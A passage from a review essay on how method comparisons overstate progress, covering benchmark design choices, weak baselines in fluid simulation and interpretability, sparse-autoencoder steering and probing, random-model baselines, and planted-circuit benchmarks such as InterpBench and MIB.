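Part of the decline may not be a fault in the methods either. SFMEB's paper included simulations with only one sample per group, and MBCdeg had never been presented as a method for such data. The team that ran the experiment also knew the methods less well than their inventors did, and might have chosen worse settings. The experiment shows that a competent rival's design can be enough to reverse a result, but with four methods and one new design for each, it can't show how often new methods decline.

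### How far a ranking can move

An earlier study by the same group shows how much freedom a researcher has even when the methods and their outputs stay the same. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, reanalysed a benchmark of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival on 18 data sets. They varied four choices, each with options that a researcher could defend:

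- which data sets to include (all 18, or one of eight subsets, such as those with many patients)
- which of two measures of accuracy to use
- how to fill in a score when a method crashed (four ways)
- how to combine the scores across data sets (four ways, including the mean and the median)

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and four more came second. The remaining method, which ignores everything about the individual patient, came third once. Ten methods came last or tied for last in some ranking.

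Since a researcher would not try all 288 combinations by accident, the team also simulated one who makes one choice at a time and keeps whichever option helps a favourite method. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and all but two needed at most two changes. The choice of accuracy measure and data sets had the largest effects. One measure depends only on whether a method puts patients in the right order of risk, while the other also depends on whether the predicted probabilities are correct.

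However, a method that used only ordinary clinical information came first or second in about half of the combinations. Selective reporting could not have produced that result for most of its rivals, so the rankings were not arbitrary.

Rankings of AI models can be fragile too. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards and applied three lenient checks to the model with the better average in each pair. That model had to lead by more than a negligible margin, win on more than 60% of the tasks, and keep its lead no matter which tasks were removed, up to a fifth of the total. In more than half of the pairs, it failed at least one check.

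### Sixty-eight winners in one family

The most lopsided count comes from a review of methods for unbalanced data. If only 2% of patients have a disease, a program can be 98% accurate by calling everyone healthy. SMOTE, a popular remedy from 2002, creates artificial examples of the rare class. It takes a rare example x and one of its nearest rare neighbours x′, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

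x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Researchers have since proposed many variants that change how SMOTE picks the examples or where it puts the new point. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed 69 studies that propose a method for unbalanced data, including many of these variants. In 68 of them, the authors reported that their own method was the best overall; 27 of these studies mentioned no exceptions, and 41 mentioned some.

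The detailed results are less one-sided. Twenty-nine papers reported scores for both the new method and plain SMOTE, and the new method won 79.0% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Twenty-four of these papers reported at least one loss for the new method. Its share of wins was 83% on AUC but only 57% on precision, the proportion of predicted rare cases that are actually rare.

A reader who wants to choose among the 68 winners learns almost nothing from the fact that each one won. Bayes' theorem shows why. The odds that a method is really the best, after its authors have said so, are

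odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim if best) / P(claim if not best)

The paper introducing the best method would almost certainly claim that it was the best. But almost all the other papers make the same claim about their own methods, so the claim is very weak evidence. The size of a win, or which rivals a method beat, can still be informative, but the papers use such different data, measures and classifiers that Intharah and colleagues don't think anyone can combine their results into a ranking.

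Two comparisons found that newer variants had little or no clear advantage over plain SMOTE. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 benchmark in which Kovács ran 85 methods of this kind on 104 data sets. The ten best had average AUCs between 0.901 and 0.904. With each of the four types of classifier, the best method beat plain SMOTE by only 0.003 to 0.009. Intharah and colleagues also reran nine variants with strong modern classifiers at fixed settings, and none had a clear advantage over SMOTE in AUC. All 68 claims could in principle be true if each method was the best until a later one beat it, but then the gains should have added up, and the best variants should be far ahead of the original by now.

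Of the 69 studies, only a preprint by Yadav and Vijay did not report a win, and it was also the only one with a protocol registered in advance. If the exception had fallen on a study at random, the chance of it being the registered one would have been 1 in 69. Despite those odds, there are several reasons to doubt that this is strong evidence that registration removes false wins.

The same study was the only one to include class weighting, a simple remedy that gives more weight to errors on rare cases in training. Comparison with a stronger rival could explain the result even if registration had no effect. Researchers who register a protocol may also be more willing to publish a disappointing result, or this method may not work very well. And the reviewers noticed the link after seeing which study was the exception, when any unusual feature of that study would have stood out. Measuring the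 effect of registration would require many registered studies and a similar group of unregistered ones.

### Four explanations

New methods could win in their own papers because of real progress, better tuning, a favourable choice of design or a preference for publishing winners. Buchka and colleagues found that newer methods still won more than half of neutral comparisons, but much less often than in their own papers. This is fairly good evidence that progress explains some of the wins in those papers, but not all of them.

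Some researchers tune their new method more than the methods they compare it with. In 35 of the 71 experimental studies that Intharah and colleagues examined, researchers chose the new method's settings, or the amount of artificial data, by looking at results on the same data they used for the final evaluation. One team considered 294 combinations of settings for its own method and two for SMOTE, an existing method.

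The more settings someone tries, the better the luckiest one looks. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the approximate size of this effect as

σ√(2 log H) / √M

where H is the number of variants, M is the number of test items and σ is the spread of scores on single items. Suppose that all the settings are equally good and that chance moves each result independently by about one percentage point. The best of 294 will then appear about 2.9 points better than it is, and the best of two about 0.6 points better. In practice, similar settings give similar results, so the gap would be smaller. But in a field where the best methods differ by a fraction of a point, even a much smaller gap could decide the winner.

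Both experiments by Nießl and colleagues show that the choice of design can change the result, but neither shows that authors choose designs for this reason. In one test of that suspicion, Intharah and colleagues expected new methods to win more often on data that the methods' authors had modified or generated than on original data. The new methods won less often on such data, in 75.3% of comparisons versus 80.1% on original data.

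Tuning and design are also hard to tell apart, even in the cross-design experiment, because either could produce the same result. PINSPlus may have performed worse on NEMO's data because it was developed on data prepared differently, or because Nießl and colleagues did not adjust its settings for the new data, as its developers would have.

Selective publication could produce the pattern even if every researcher were scrupulous. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets lucky, and one adjusts the method until it wins, so readers see only two successes. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) found signs of such selection in work on simulating fluids.

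Selective publication alone could explain the figures from Buchka and colleagues if losing methods were published a tenth as often as winning ones. Suppose that a new method has a 64.3% chance of winning any fair comparison, and that every team compares fairly. With that degree of selection, new methods would win about 95% of the comparisons in the papers that introduce them, which is almost exactly what Buchka and colleagues found. Their data therefore can't show whether authors bias their comparisons or only fail to publish the ones they lose. Finding out would require information about the unpublished attempts.

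### From measured results to ticks

Most of these studies come from bioinformatics, statistics and the analysis of tabular data. None of them tests interpretability methods or directly examines ticks and crosses, so the 30-point drop that Buchka and colleagues found does not show how much to discount the claims in a checklist table.

Luck in tuning mostly doesn't affect feature-checklist tables. Whether a method needs labelled examples, for instance, doesn't vary from one run to the next, so trying many settings won't turn a cross into a tick. The exceptions are columns that depend on a measured score.

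Authors also choose the design of a checklist table, and they have even more freedom there than in an experiment. They can pick an experiment's data sets and measures, but they still have to run it, and the result may disappoint. Most of the SMOTE papers with side-by-side scores reported at least one loss, and Envision came last in its own test. In a checklist table, authors can avoid a cross in their own row by choosing the columns late, without running anything. A row with every feature checked is therefore weaker evidence than a measured win, and even the measured wins in papers that introduce a method shrink when other people repeat the comparison.

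Unequal familiarity probably carries over as well, because authors often know a rival only from its paper.

The closest equivalent to swapping designs would be to mark each method under the columns of a rival's table. The two agent-benchmark tables in which AgentHarm received opposite marks are close to this. The outcome depended on which team's choices applied, as it did for PINSPlus on two versions of the same cancer data.

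## Weak and missing baselines

Authors can win a comparison by leaving out the rival method most likely to beat theirs, running it badly, or comparing the two at different levels of accuracy or compute. For example, a method that gives rough answers in a second may look much faster than one that gives precise answers in a minute, but the second method might be just as fast if it only had to give rough answers.

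### Speed claims in fluid simulation

The most detailed study of this problem is about programs that simulate fluids. Engineers describe a flow with equations that relate its change over time to its variation in space. A standard solver divides space into a grid and works out the flow step by step, which can take a long time, so many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim searched for every such paper up to April 2023 that compared its speed with a standard solver's. They judged the comparisons by two rules:

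- **Equal terms:** compare the methods at equal accuracy or equal running time.
- **An efficient rival:** compare with a standard solver that suits the equation.

The rule about equal terms matters because a standard solver can run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. If the squares of a two-dimensional grid are made four times as wide, there are a sixteenth as many of them. The solver can usually also take time steps four times as long, so the work falls about 64-fold. Anyone who ignores the loss of accuracy could mistake this for a 64-fold improvement in the solver.

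McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers, 76 of which claimed to beat a standard solver. Of those 76, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 14 made a fair comparison, and two were doubtful. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure about a rule, they counted it as satisfied. The fair papers tended to report smaller gains. They also emailed every paper's authors and received 15 replies, seven agreeing with their verdicts and six disagreeing. They then changed six entries in their table.

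The most cited of the 76 papers introduced the Fourier neural operator, a neural network, and said it was up to 1,000 times faster than traditional solvers. In the paper's speed comparison, the network took 0.005 seconds and a standard solver on a 256 by 256 grid took 2.2 seconds. The paper did not coarsen the solver's grid to match the network's accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim reran the task with another type of solver on a 7 by 7 grid, with several numbers for each square. The network was then only seven times faster, and it ran on a graphics processor while the solver ran on a laptop CPU.

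They repeated this for ten papers, and in seven the stronger baseline beat the neural network. They aren't entirely neutral, since the solver in the Fourier example follows a scheme that Hakim helped publish. But they released their code, so anyone can check the result by running it.

Speed per run also leaves out the cost of building the network. McGreivy and Hakim recommend that authors report the number of runs, N, after which the network has paid for itself:

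N = (time to generate data + time to train) / (t − t/s)

where t is the standard solver's time for one run and s is the speed-up. Suppose that data and training take ten hours and the solver takes one second. With a speed-up of 7, the network breaks even after 42,000 runs, and with a speed-up of 1,000, after about 36,000. The headline number therefore hardly matters here, whereas the choice of solver matters a great deal. If a better solver needs only a hundredth of a second, and the network is still seven times faster, it breaks even after 4.2 million runs.

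### Slow methods that nobody timed

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for results that researchers had left out. In a sample of 232 abstracts from this field that described results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

They then compared the 76 papers with 60 that used physics-informed neural networks, a popular approach that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers. Relative speed appeared in the abstracts of 80% of the 76 papers, which had favourable results, and 8% of the 60 papers on the slower approach.

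This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the group of 76 includes only papers that reported a speed comparison somewhere. Only seven of the 60 reported one anywhere, and five of those seven put it in the abstract, a rate similar to the 80%. The other 53 are better evidence, because they reported their network's accuracy but no speed comparison. All of them had used a standard solver to generate the data for checking that accuracy, so the researchers must have had a good idea of how long the solver took.

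### Beating a guess and beating the best

A paper needs a strong baseline to show whether its method improves on what people already have. It also needs an uninformed baseline, such as a program that labels every patient healthy, to show whether the method has learned anything.

Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS – Not Even Wrong?*, checked for uninformed and state-of-the-art baselines in the 2017 papers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. They narrowed 679 abstracts to 121 papers that introduced a method for making predictions from labelled data. Of these, 91% reported no uninformed baseline, only 55% reported a state-of-the-art one, and 3% made a formal statistical comparison between methods.

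Some of these omissions are harmless. If there are ten equally common answers, readers can work out that guessing gets 10%. Some of the papers without a state-of-the-art baseline compared their method with a reasonable alternative, and at least one explained why it had no such baseline. The review also covers only one year of one conference.

Public leaderboards remove part of the problem, since an author can't leave the current leader out of someone else's table. But they don't always establish which rival is strongest. Oh applied the three checks described in the previous section to about 1,700 pairs of models from the top 20 (or 14, on two boards) on each of ten leaderboards. The share of pairs in which the better-scoring model failed at least one check ranged from 39% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 75% on a test of forecasting. On MMLU, the top two models differed by 0.0007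 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the forecasting test, the share was 75% when the leaderboard used squared errors and 62% when it used absolute errors, with the same models and data.

These failures show that the evidence for a ranking is thin, though the ranking may still be right. Authors who compare their method with "the best existing model" may therefore be comparing it with the winner of a near tie. Oh advises reviewers to think twice before asking for more baselines, since such requests can push authors to chase fragile leaderboard positions. That advice suits fields with crowded leaderboards better than interpretability, where the missing baseline has often been much simpler than a leading method.

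### Prompting against sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to steer a model. They strengthen one feature, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model's text should turn to that subject. An obvious baseline is to ask the model to mention the bridge.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, put both in the same comparison. They tested two layers in each of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

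score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which is zero if any rating is zero. Steering too weakly leaves out the concept and steering too strongly ruins the answer, so this score punishes both.

One of the simplest rivals, difference-in-means, needs almost no training. Researchers average the activations over texts that contain the concept, subtract the average over texts that don't, and add a multiple of the result to the model's activations. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text, measured by AUC. These are some of the averages:

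| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, the new method in *AxBench* | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

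Prompting scored more than five times as high as the sparse autoencoders at steering. Difference-in-means also beat them, though less decisively, winning on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. Wu and colleagues' own method did not come first in either column.

On the detection test, a classifier that only counts words, and never sees the model's activations, did about as well as the better version of the sparse autoencoder. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method has read anything from inside the model. The text-only baseline raises the same problem for activation descriptions. Wu and colleagues generated the test data with a language model, and they note that a word-count classifier can exploit statistical quirks in such text.

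The comparison disadvantaged sparse autoencoders in one respect, because the concepts came from automatically generated labels for the autoencoders' own features. If a label was wrong, the feature would steer towards something else and score zero, whereas the trained methods learned the concept from up to 144 examples that matched the label. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result. When they used the examples to pick a better feature, detection improved greatly but steering didn't.

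### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, addressed the problem of labels. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and steered Gemma 2 9B with them. On several forums the features scored about as well as the LoRA baseline in *AxBench*, far above the original result for sparse autoencoders. They tuned their procedure on one layer, and it also worked on a held-out layer.

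This is good evidence that bad labels lowered the features' scores, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from *AxBench* and did not run LoRA on their new concepts. They did rerun prompting, and its score rose too, possibly because the forum tags were simpler than the old labels. LoRA might have improved for the same reason. They also kept only the features that best matched a tag, chosen partly with a measure that predicts how well a feature steers, so the result doesn't describe typical features.

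Prompting still won, though Jørgensen and Hansen think it can seem an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reason not to count the loss against the features, but someone who wants a poem about baseball only cares which method works better. A better defence of steering would be a task where prompting fails. Wu and colleagues mention that users can get around prompts with jailbreaks, inputs designed to defeat a model's restrictions, but *AxBench* doesn't test for this.

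### A baseline run badly

Sparse autoencoders could also help with probes, the classifiers that researchers train on activations. If each feature stands for one recognisable concept, a probe that uses a few features should need less data and be harder to mislead than one that uses the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. They chose conditions in which the features ought to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong training labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

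Kantamneni and colleagues imitated someone choosing from a set of tools. For each task with reliable validation data, they picked the probe that did best on that data and then measured it on test data. They did this once with five kinds of ordinary probe and again with sparse-autoencoder probes added. Choosing on validation data avoids the inflated score that would come from trying many probes and reporting the best test result. Under normal conditions, sparse-autoencoder probes were selected on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them brought no average gain with scarce data or unequal classes either. With wrong labels or shifted data, where validation data is unreliable, the researchers compared the two kinds of probe directly, and ordinary ones did better on average.

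Bricken and colleagues found that sparse-autoencoder probes had a slight advantage over ordinary probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues later tried to find out why. The earlier study used a single data set and combined information from all the words of a text by taking each feature's highest value. This works for features, which are usually zero and become large when their concept appears. For the ordinary probe, the study took the highest value of each raw activation, but single activations seldom have a meaning of their own, so their highest values aren't very informative.

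Kantamneni and colleagues built a stronger rival that learns which words to attend to. If xₜ is the list of activations at word t, the probe's score for the text is

Σₜ wₜ(xₜ · v), where wₜ is proportional to exp(xₜ · q)

The list v is the direction that the probe looks for, and q determines how much weight each word receives. Training sets both. The share of comparisons won by the sparse-autoencoder probes depended heavily on the opposition:

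| Sparse-autoencoder probe | Ordinary probe | Share won by sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Last word only | Last word only | 2.2% |
| All words | Last word only | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last word and learned weights | 8.7% |

Someone who stopped at the middle row would have reported a ninefold improvement with accurate numbers, but part of that improvement came from reading the whole text, which an ordinary probe can also do.

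### Models that have learned nothing

*AxBench* and the probe study added strong competing methods as baselines. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) added an uninformed baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, so there was no learned computation to find.

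In the usual test of whether features are interpretable, one language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes an explanation, such as "words about economic development". A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether the words marked in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. Heap and colleagues ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 features from each autoencoder.

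The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, and the score fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it often can't distinguish learned structure from structure already in the text.

The random models' features suggest how this happens. One was active on the word "trainers" and another on "papers". A random network still turns the same word into the same numbers every time, so a feature can pick out a single word, and such a feature is easy to explain.

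Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each sparse autoencoder feature's activity was spread over different words. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers handle more abstract ideas, while in random models it stayed low. The autoencoders seem to have found something extra in the trained models that the standard score didn't detect.

In 2026 a second team moved the randomness from the language model to the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, worked with ordinary trained models but fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, either the directions it uses to rebuild activations or the patterns that decide when a feature is active. The main results were:

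| Test | Fully trained autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The rest of each autoencoder in these baselines is still trained. In one version, which did well on reconstruction and interpretability, each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. At that limit, 36% of a direction's squared length is orthogonal to where it started, which leaves considerable room for learning. Even so, if the tests measured whether an autoencoder had found a model's true features, such a severe restriction should have lowered scores by more than a few points. Korznikov and colleagues propose the baselines as a routine check for new designs.

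### Why these rivals have no row

A checklist table makes such omissions easy. Suppose a paper on sparse autoencoders compared them with two methods from *AxBench*. The ticks below fairly describe the three methods. The last column gives their steering scores, which a checklist table would leave out.

| Method | Works on activations | Needs no labelled examples | Can suggest unexpected concepts | Steering score |
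|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 0.894 |
| Difference-in-means | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.165 |

The sparse autoencoder beats both rivals on the checklist but performs worst on the task. The columns describe how a method works and what it requires, and a simple baseline may lack most of those properties because it doesn't need them. A tick under "Works on activations" doesn't help someone who only wants the model to talk about bridges.

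Prompting would probably not appear in the table, because authors usually take their rows from published methods they can cite, and no interpretability paper introduced asking a model a question as a method. A random network fits even less well. Its absence looks natural because nobody proposes it as a way to understand language models, yet a random network shows how little a high interpretability score can mean. Authors who tick "Interpretable features" because of a high score may be reporting a property that a random model would share.

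A feature-checklist table also doesn't show whether a baseline was run badly. The ordinary probe in the study by Bricken and colleagues would get the same ticks whether it used the highest activations or learned weights, even though this choice affects its accuracy.

McGreivy and Hakim's main table is also a grid of ticks and crosses, with a row for each of the 76 papers and columns for the two rules. It avoids these problems because its marks describe the quality of comparisons that someone has already run, and a supplement explains the marks in each row.

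### The case for discovery

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that steering and probing are the wrong tests, because in both the researcher starts with a concept and uses a method to produce or detect it. A sparse autoencoder starts with no list of concepts, so it may reveal some that nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the trained methods competing with sparse autoencoders need the concepts specified beforehand, and say the two approaches can complement each other. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering as controlled damage to a model, which has limited use in a product but is valuable in research for checking whether a feature's label is right.

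The probe study contains a small example of discovery. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it disagreed with many labels in CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the sentences labelled as grammatical turned out to be ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary probe also revealed these errors, and they count this as a case where the baseline performs as well as the feature. However, they went back to the ordinary probe after learning from the feature what to look for. The feature was also considerably more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences.

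A fair test of discovery would give one team sparse autoencoders and another team simple tools, tell neither what is wrong with the data, and count what each finds. None of these studies did that, so their negative results neither refute nor support the argument from discovery. The random baselines do make that argument harder to defend, because a researcher who explores thousands of readable features needs a way to tell which ones reflect what the model has learned. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a perfect list of a model's features might improve probes only slightly. They suggest testing this on toy models whose true features are known, such as ones trained on board games.

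## Models with planted circuits as a shared test

Researchers can check an interpretability method on toy models with known features, and they can check a circuit-discovery method on a model built around a circuit chosen in advance. In an ordinary trained model nobody knows the correct circuit, so people who propose a discovery method usually compare the circuit it finds with one worked out by hand, or measure the found circuit's faithfulness. Circuits worked out by hand can be incomplete, and common measures of faithfulness give different results. With a planted circuit, the people who propose a method no longer decide what counts as the right answer.

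### Compiling a program into a model

The most exact way to plant a circuit is to write a program and translate it into a model. Tracr, a tool that Lindner, Kramár and colleagues published in 2023, does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. Most language models are transformers. The two main kinds of component in a transformer are attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

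One such program takes a row of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For the input c, x, a, the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. Tracr turns each of the program's two steps into a component. An MLP block marks each position as 1 if it holds an "x" and 0 if it doesn't, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks up to each position. The circuit consists of these two components and their connections, so a method's result is wrong if it includes some other head.

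The drawback of compiled models is that they are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two concepts share the same numbers, whereas concepts in trained networks often seem to. A discovery method could do well on a compiled model only by picking out the nonzero parts.

### Training a model to follow the program

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used the compiled model as a blueprint and trained a second, more ordinary transformer to work the same way inside. They matched each attention head in the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP block to the MLP block in that layer. The new model has up to four heads per layer, while the compiled one usually has one or two, so some of the new model's heads have no match.

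Training relies on a kind of experiment called an interchange intervention. Someone runs a model on one input, the base b, but overwrites the activations of a component V with those it would have on another input, the source s. Write I(M, b, s, V) for the output of model M after this swap. If H is the compiled model, N is the new one and Π(V) is the part of N matched to V, the matching loss is

Σ L( I(H, b, s, V), I(N, b, s, Π(V)) )

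where L measures the difference between two outputs and the sum runs over pairs of inputs. The loss is low if the same swap has the same effect in both models. In the program that counts x's, suppose the base is c, x, a and the source is x, x, a. Swapping in the source's marks changes the compiled model's output to 1, 1, 2/3, and the new model should give the same answer when someone swaps the activations of its matched MLP block.

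This loss comes from an earlier method by Geiger and colleagues, and it has a loophole: it never tests the left-over components. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a blueprint that computes 3x + 2 and a new model with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. One way for things to go wrong would be for the model to add up these three values:

| Node | In the circuit? | Value |
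|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3x |
| B | No | x + 1 |
| C | No | 1 − x |

The sum is always 3x + 2, so the model is always correct. Node A also passes every swap, because the x's in B and C cancel. If the base is 1 and the source is 4, swapping A gives 12 + 2 + 0 = 14, which matches the blueprint. But swapping B gives 3 + 5 + 0 = 8 when the answer should still be 5, so B affects the output even though it is supposed to be outside the circuit.

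Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss,

Σ L( y_b, I(N, b, s, U) )

where U is a component with no counterpart in the blueprint and y_b is the correct output for the base. The loss is low if overwriting U leaves the answer unchanged. In the example it would penalise the gap between 8 and 5. A third loss checks that the model gives correct answers when nobody intervenes.

The strictness loss still allows a left-over component to contribute a constant. Nodes B and C could each supply 1 whatever the input. Swapping their activations between inputs would never reveal this, but replacing B with zero would, because the output would drop to 3x + 1. This may explain why Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit affected the output when they replaced activations with averages, but some components outside it did too when they used zeros. They accept that the planted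 circuits may not be "entirely true", but note that many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

Training with the strictness loss left components outside the circuit with only small effects on the output, whereas several had large effects in models trained without it. The weights also looked much more like those of a normally trained model than the compiled weights did. The benchmark contains 86 models, nearly all based on compiled programs. One of the others implements a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

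### Scoring a method against the known circuit

A discovery method usually scores every connection in the model or produces a series of circuits as a threshold varies. At each threshold, a researcher can measure what fraction of the planted connections the method includes and what fraction of the other connections it includes by mistake. The area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second is the AUROC, which earlier sections called AUC. Here it is the chance that a planted connection scores higher than one outside the circuit.

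A method can have a high AUROC and still recover the planted circuit poorly, because most of the model's connections lie outside that circuit. Suppose a model has 262 connections, 15 of them in the planted circuit. If a method ranks 12 wrong connections first, followed by the 15 right ones, its AUROC is 1 − 12/247, or about 0.95. But a circuit made of the 15 highest-scoring connections would contain 12 wrong ones.

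In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on some planted circuits and used it to find others. Its median AUROC on 16 held-out models was 0.946. But when they let it keep no more connections than the planted circuit had, a median of 53% of those it kept were correct, and it found 46% of the circuit. They also report that three existing methods did better on both percentages.

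### Five discovery methods compared

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of their models to compare five methods:

| Method | How it chooses a circuit |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Replaces the signal on one connection at a time and removes the connection if the output barely changes |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | Learns which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | Does the same for connections |
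| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing every connection at once |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | Averages the gradients at several points between two inputs |

An earlier comparison, on a handful of tasks and mostly against hand-made circuits, found ACDC and node-level subnetwork probing about equally good. On the planted circuits, ACDC did significantly better (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC result beat a randomly chosen node-level probing result about 74% of the time. ACDC also did significantly better than edge-level probing and EAP, but not significantly better than EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on this benchmark, which is too strong because 16 models may be too few to detect a modest difference.

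The way the circuits were planted may explain part of the ranking. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in these models were very small, perhaps because they had trained each model until it passed every swap in the validation data. EAP and subnetwork probing rely on gradients, whereas ACDC does not. EAP-IG also relies on them and did well, so small gradients can't be the whole explanation. But they weaken the argument that InterpBench is a worst-case test, in which a method that fails on these small models can't be trusted on large ones. A method could fail here because of a quirk that large models don't have.

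The comparison also falls short of the standard for neutral studies that Boulesteix and colleagues proposed, because Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had the initial idea for InterpBench, also co-authored the paper that introduced ACDC. The planted circuits limit how much this could bias the comparison, since nobody could adjust the correct answer to suit ACDC, and anyone can rerun the comparison on the released models.

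### MIB and the tasks without an answer

MIB, a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, combines a planted circuit with ordinary language models. It has two tracks, which between them cover four tasks and five models. In the circuit track, one of the models is an InterpBench model with a planted IOI circuit, so the benchmark can score a method by AUROC. The other models are ordinary ones with no known answer, and the benchmark uses faithfulness instead:

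f = (performance of the circuit − performance with everything replaced) / (performance of the whole model − performance with everything replaced)

A circuit that performs as well as the whole model has an f of 1. MIB measures f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots the results as a curve. One of its two scores is the area under this curve, which increases with performance even when a circuit outperforms the whole model. The other, the circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and 1, so it increases when a circuit performs either better or worse than the model.

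The second track tests whether a method can locate an intermediate quantity, such as the carried digit in a sum. The benchmark's makers write down the steps they think a model follows. A method scores well if swapping the activations it locates changes the output as those steps predict. The target is a hypothesis about the model rather than something built into it.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods, such as the EAP family, and methods that learn which parts of the model to keep did best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search, which learns a direction in the activations from labelled examples, did best at finding intermediate quantities. Sparse-autoencoder features did no better than single neurons. These results agree with the steering and probing results in the previous section, although the best method again had the advantage of labelled examples.

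Planted circuits let researchers check whether faithfulness is a good substitute for a known answer. Tan and colleagues measured both faithfulness and agreement with the planted circuit on the same 16 models. The table shows results for six of their methods. Average precision measures how well a method ranks the planted connections above the others. A lower circuit–model distance is better.

| Method | Average precision | Circuit–model distance |
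|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.054 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.043 |
| Edge-level subnetwork probing | 0.509 | 0.047 |
| Tan and colleagues' trained network | 0.489 | 0.179 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.168 |
| Node-level subnetwork probing | 0.352 | 0.138 |

The same three methods score best on both measures, but the rest rank differently. Node-level probing was the worst at recovering the planted connections, yet its circuits preserved the models' behaviour better than those of two other methods. Edge-level probing and the trained network had almost the same precision but very different scores for preserving behaviour. A circuit can evidently preserve a model's behaviour without containing the connections planted to produce it.

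### Labels for what each component does

Finding a circuit leaves open what its parts do. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built a benchmark for that step, AgenticInterpBench, from 84 of the InterpBench models. They left out IOI because language models may have read about its circuit. Since each component implements a known line of a program, they could look up its job and label it. There are 163 labelled components, with five roles:

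| Role | Type of component | What it does | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP block | Transforms the value at each position | 72 |
| Combiner | MLP block | Merges two or more signals | 33 |
| Indicator | MLP block | Marks whether a token has some property | 15 |
| Aggregator | Attention head | Summarises several positions, for instance as a count | 32 |
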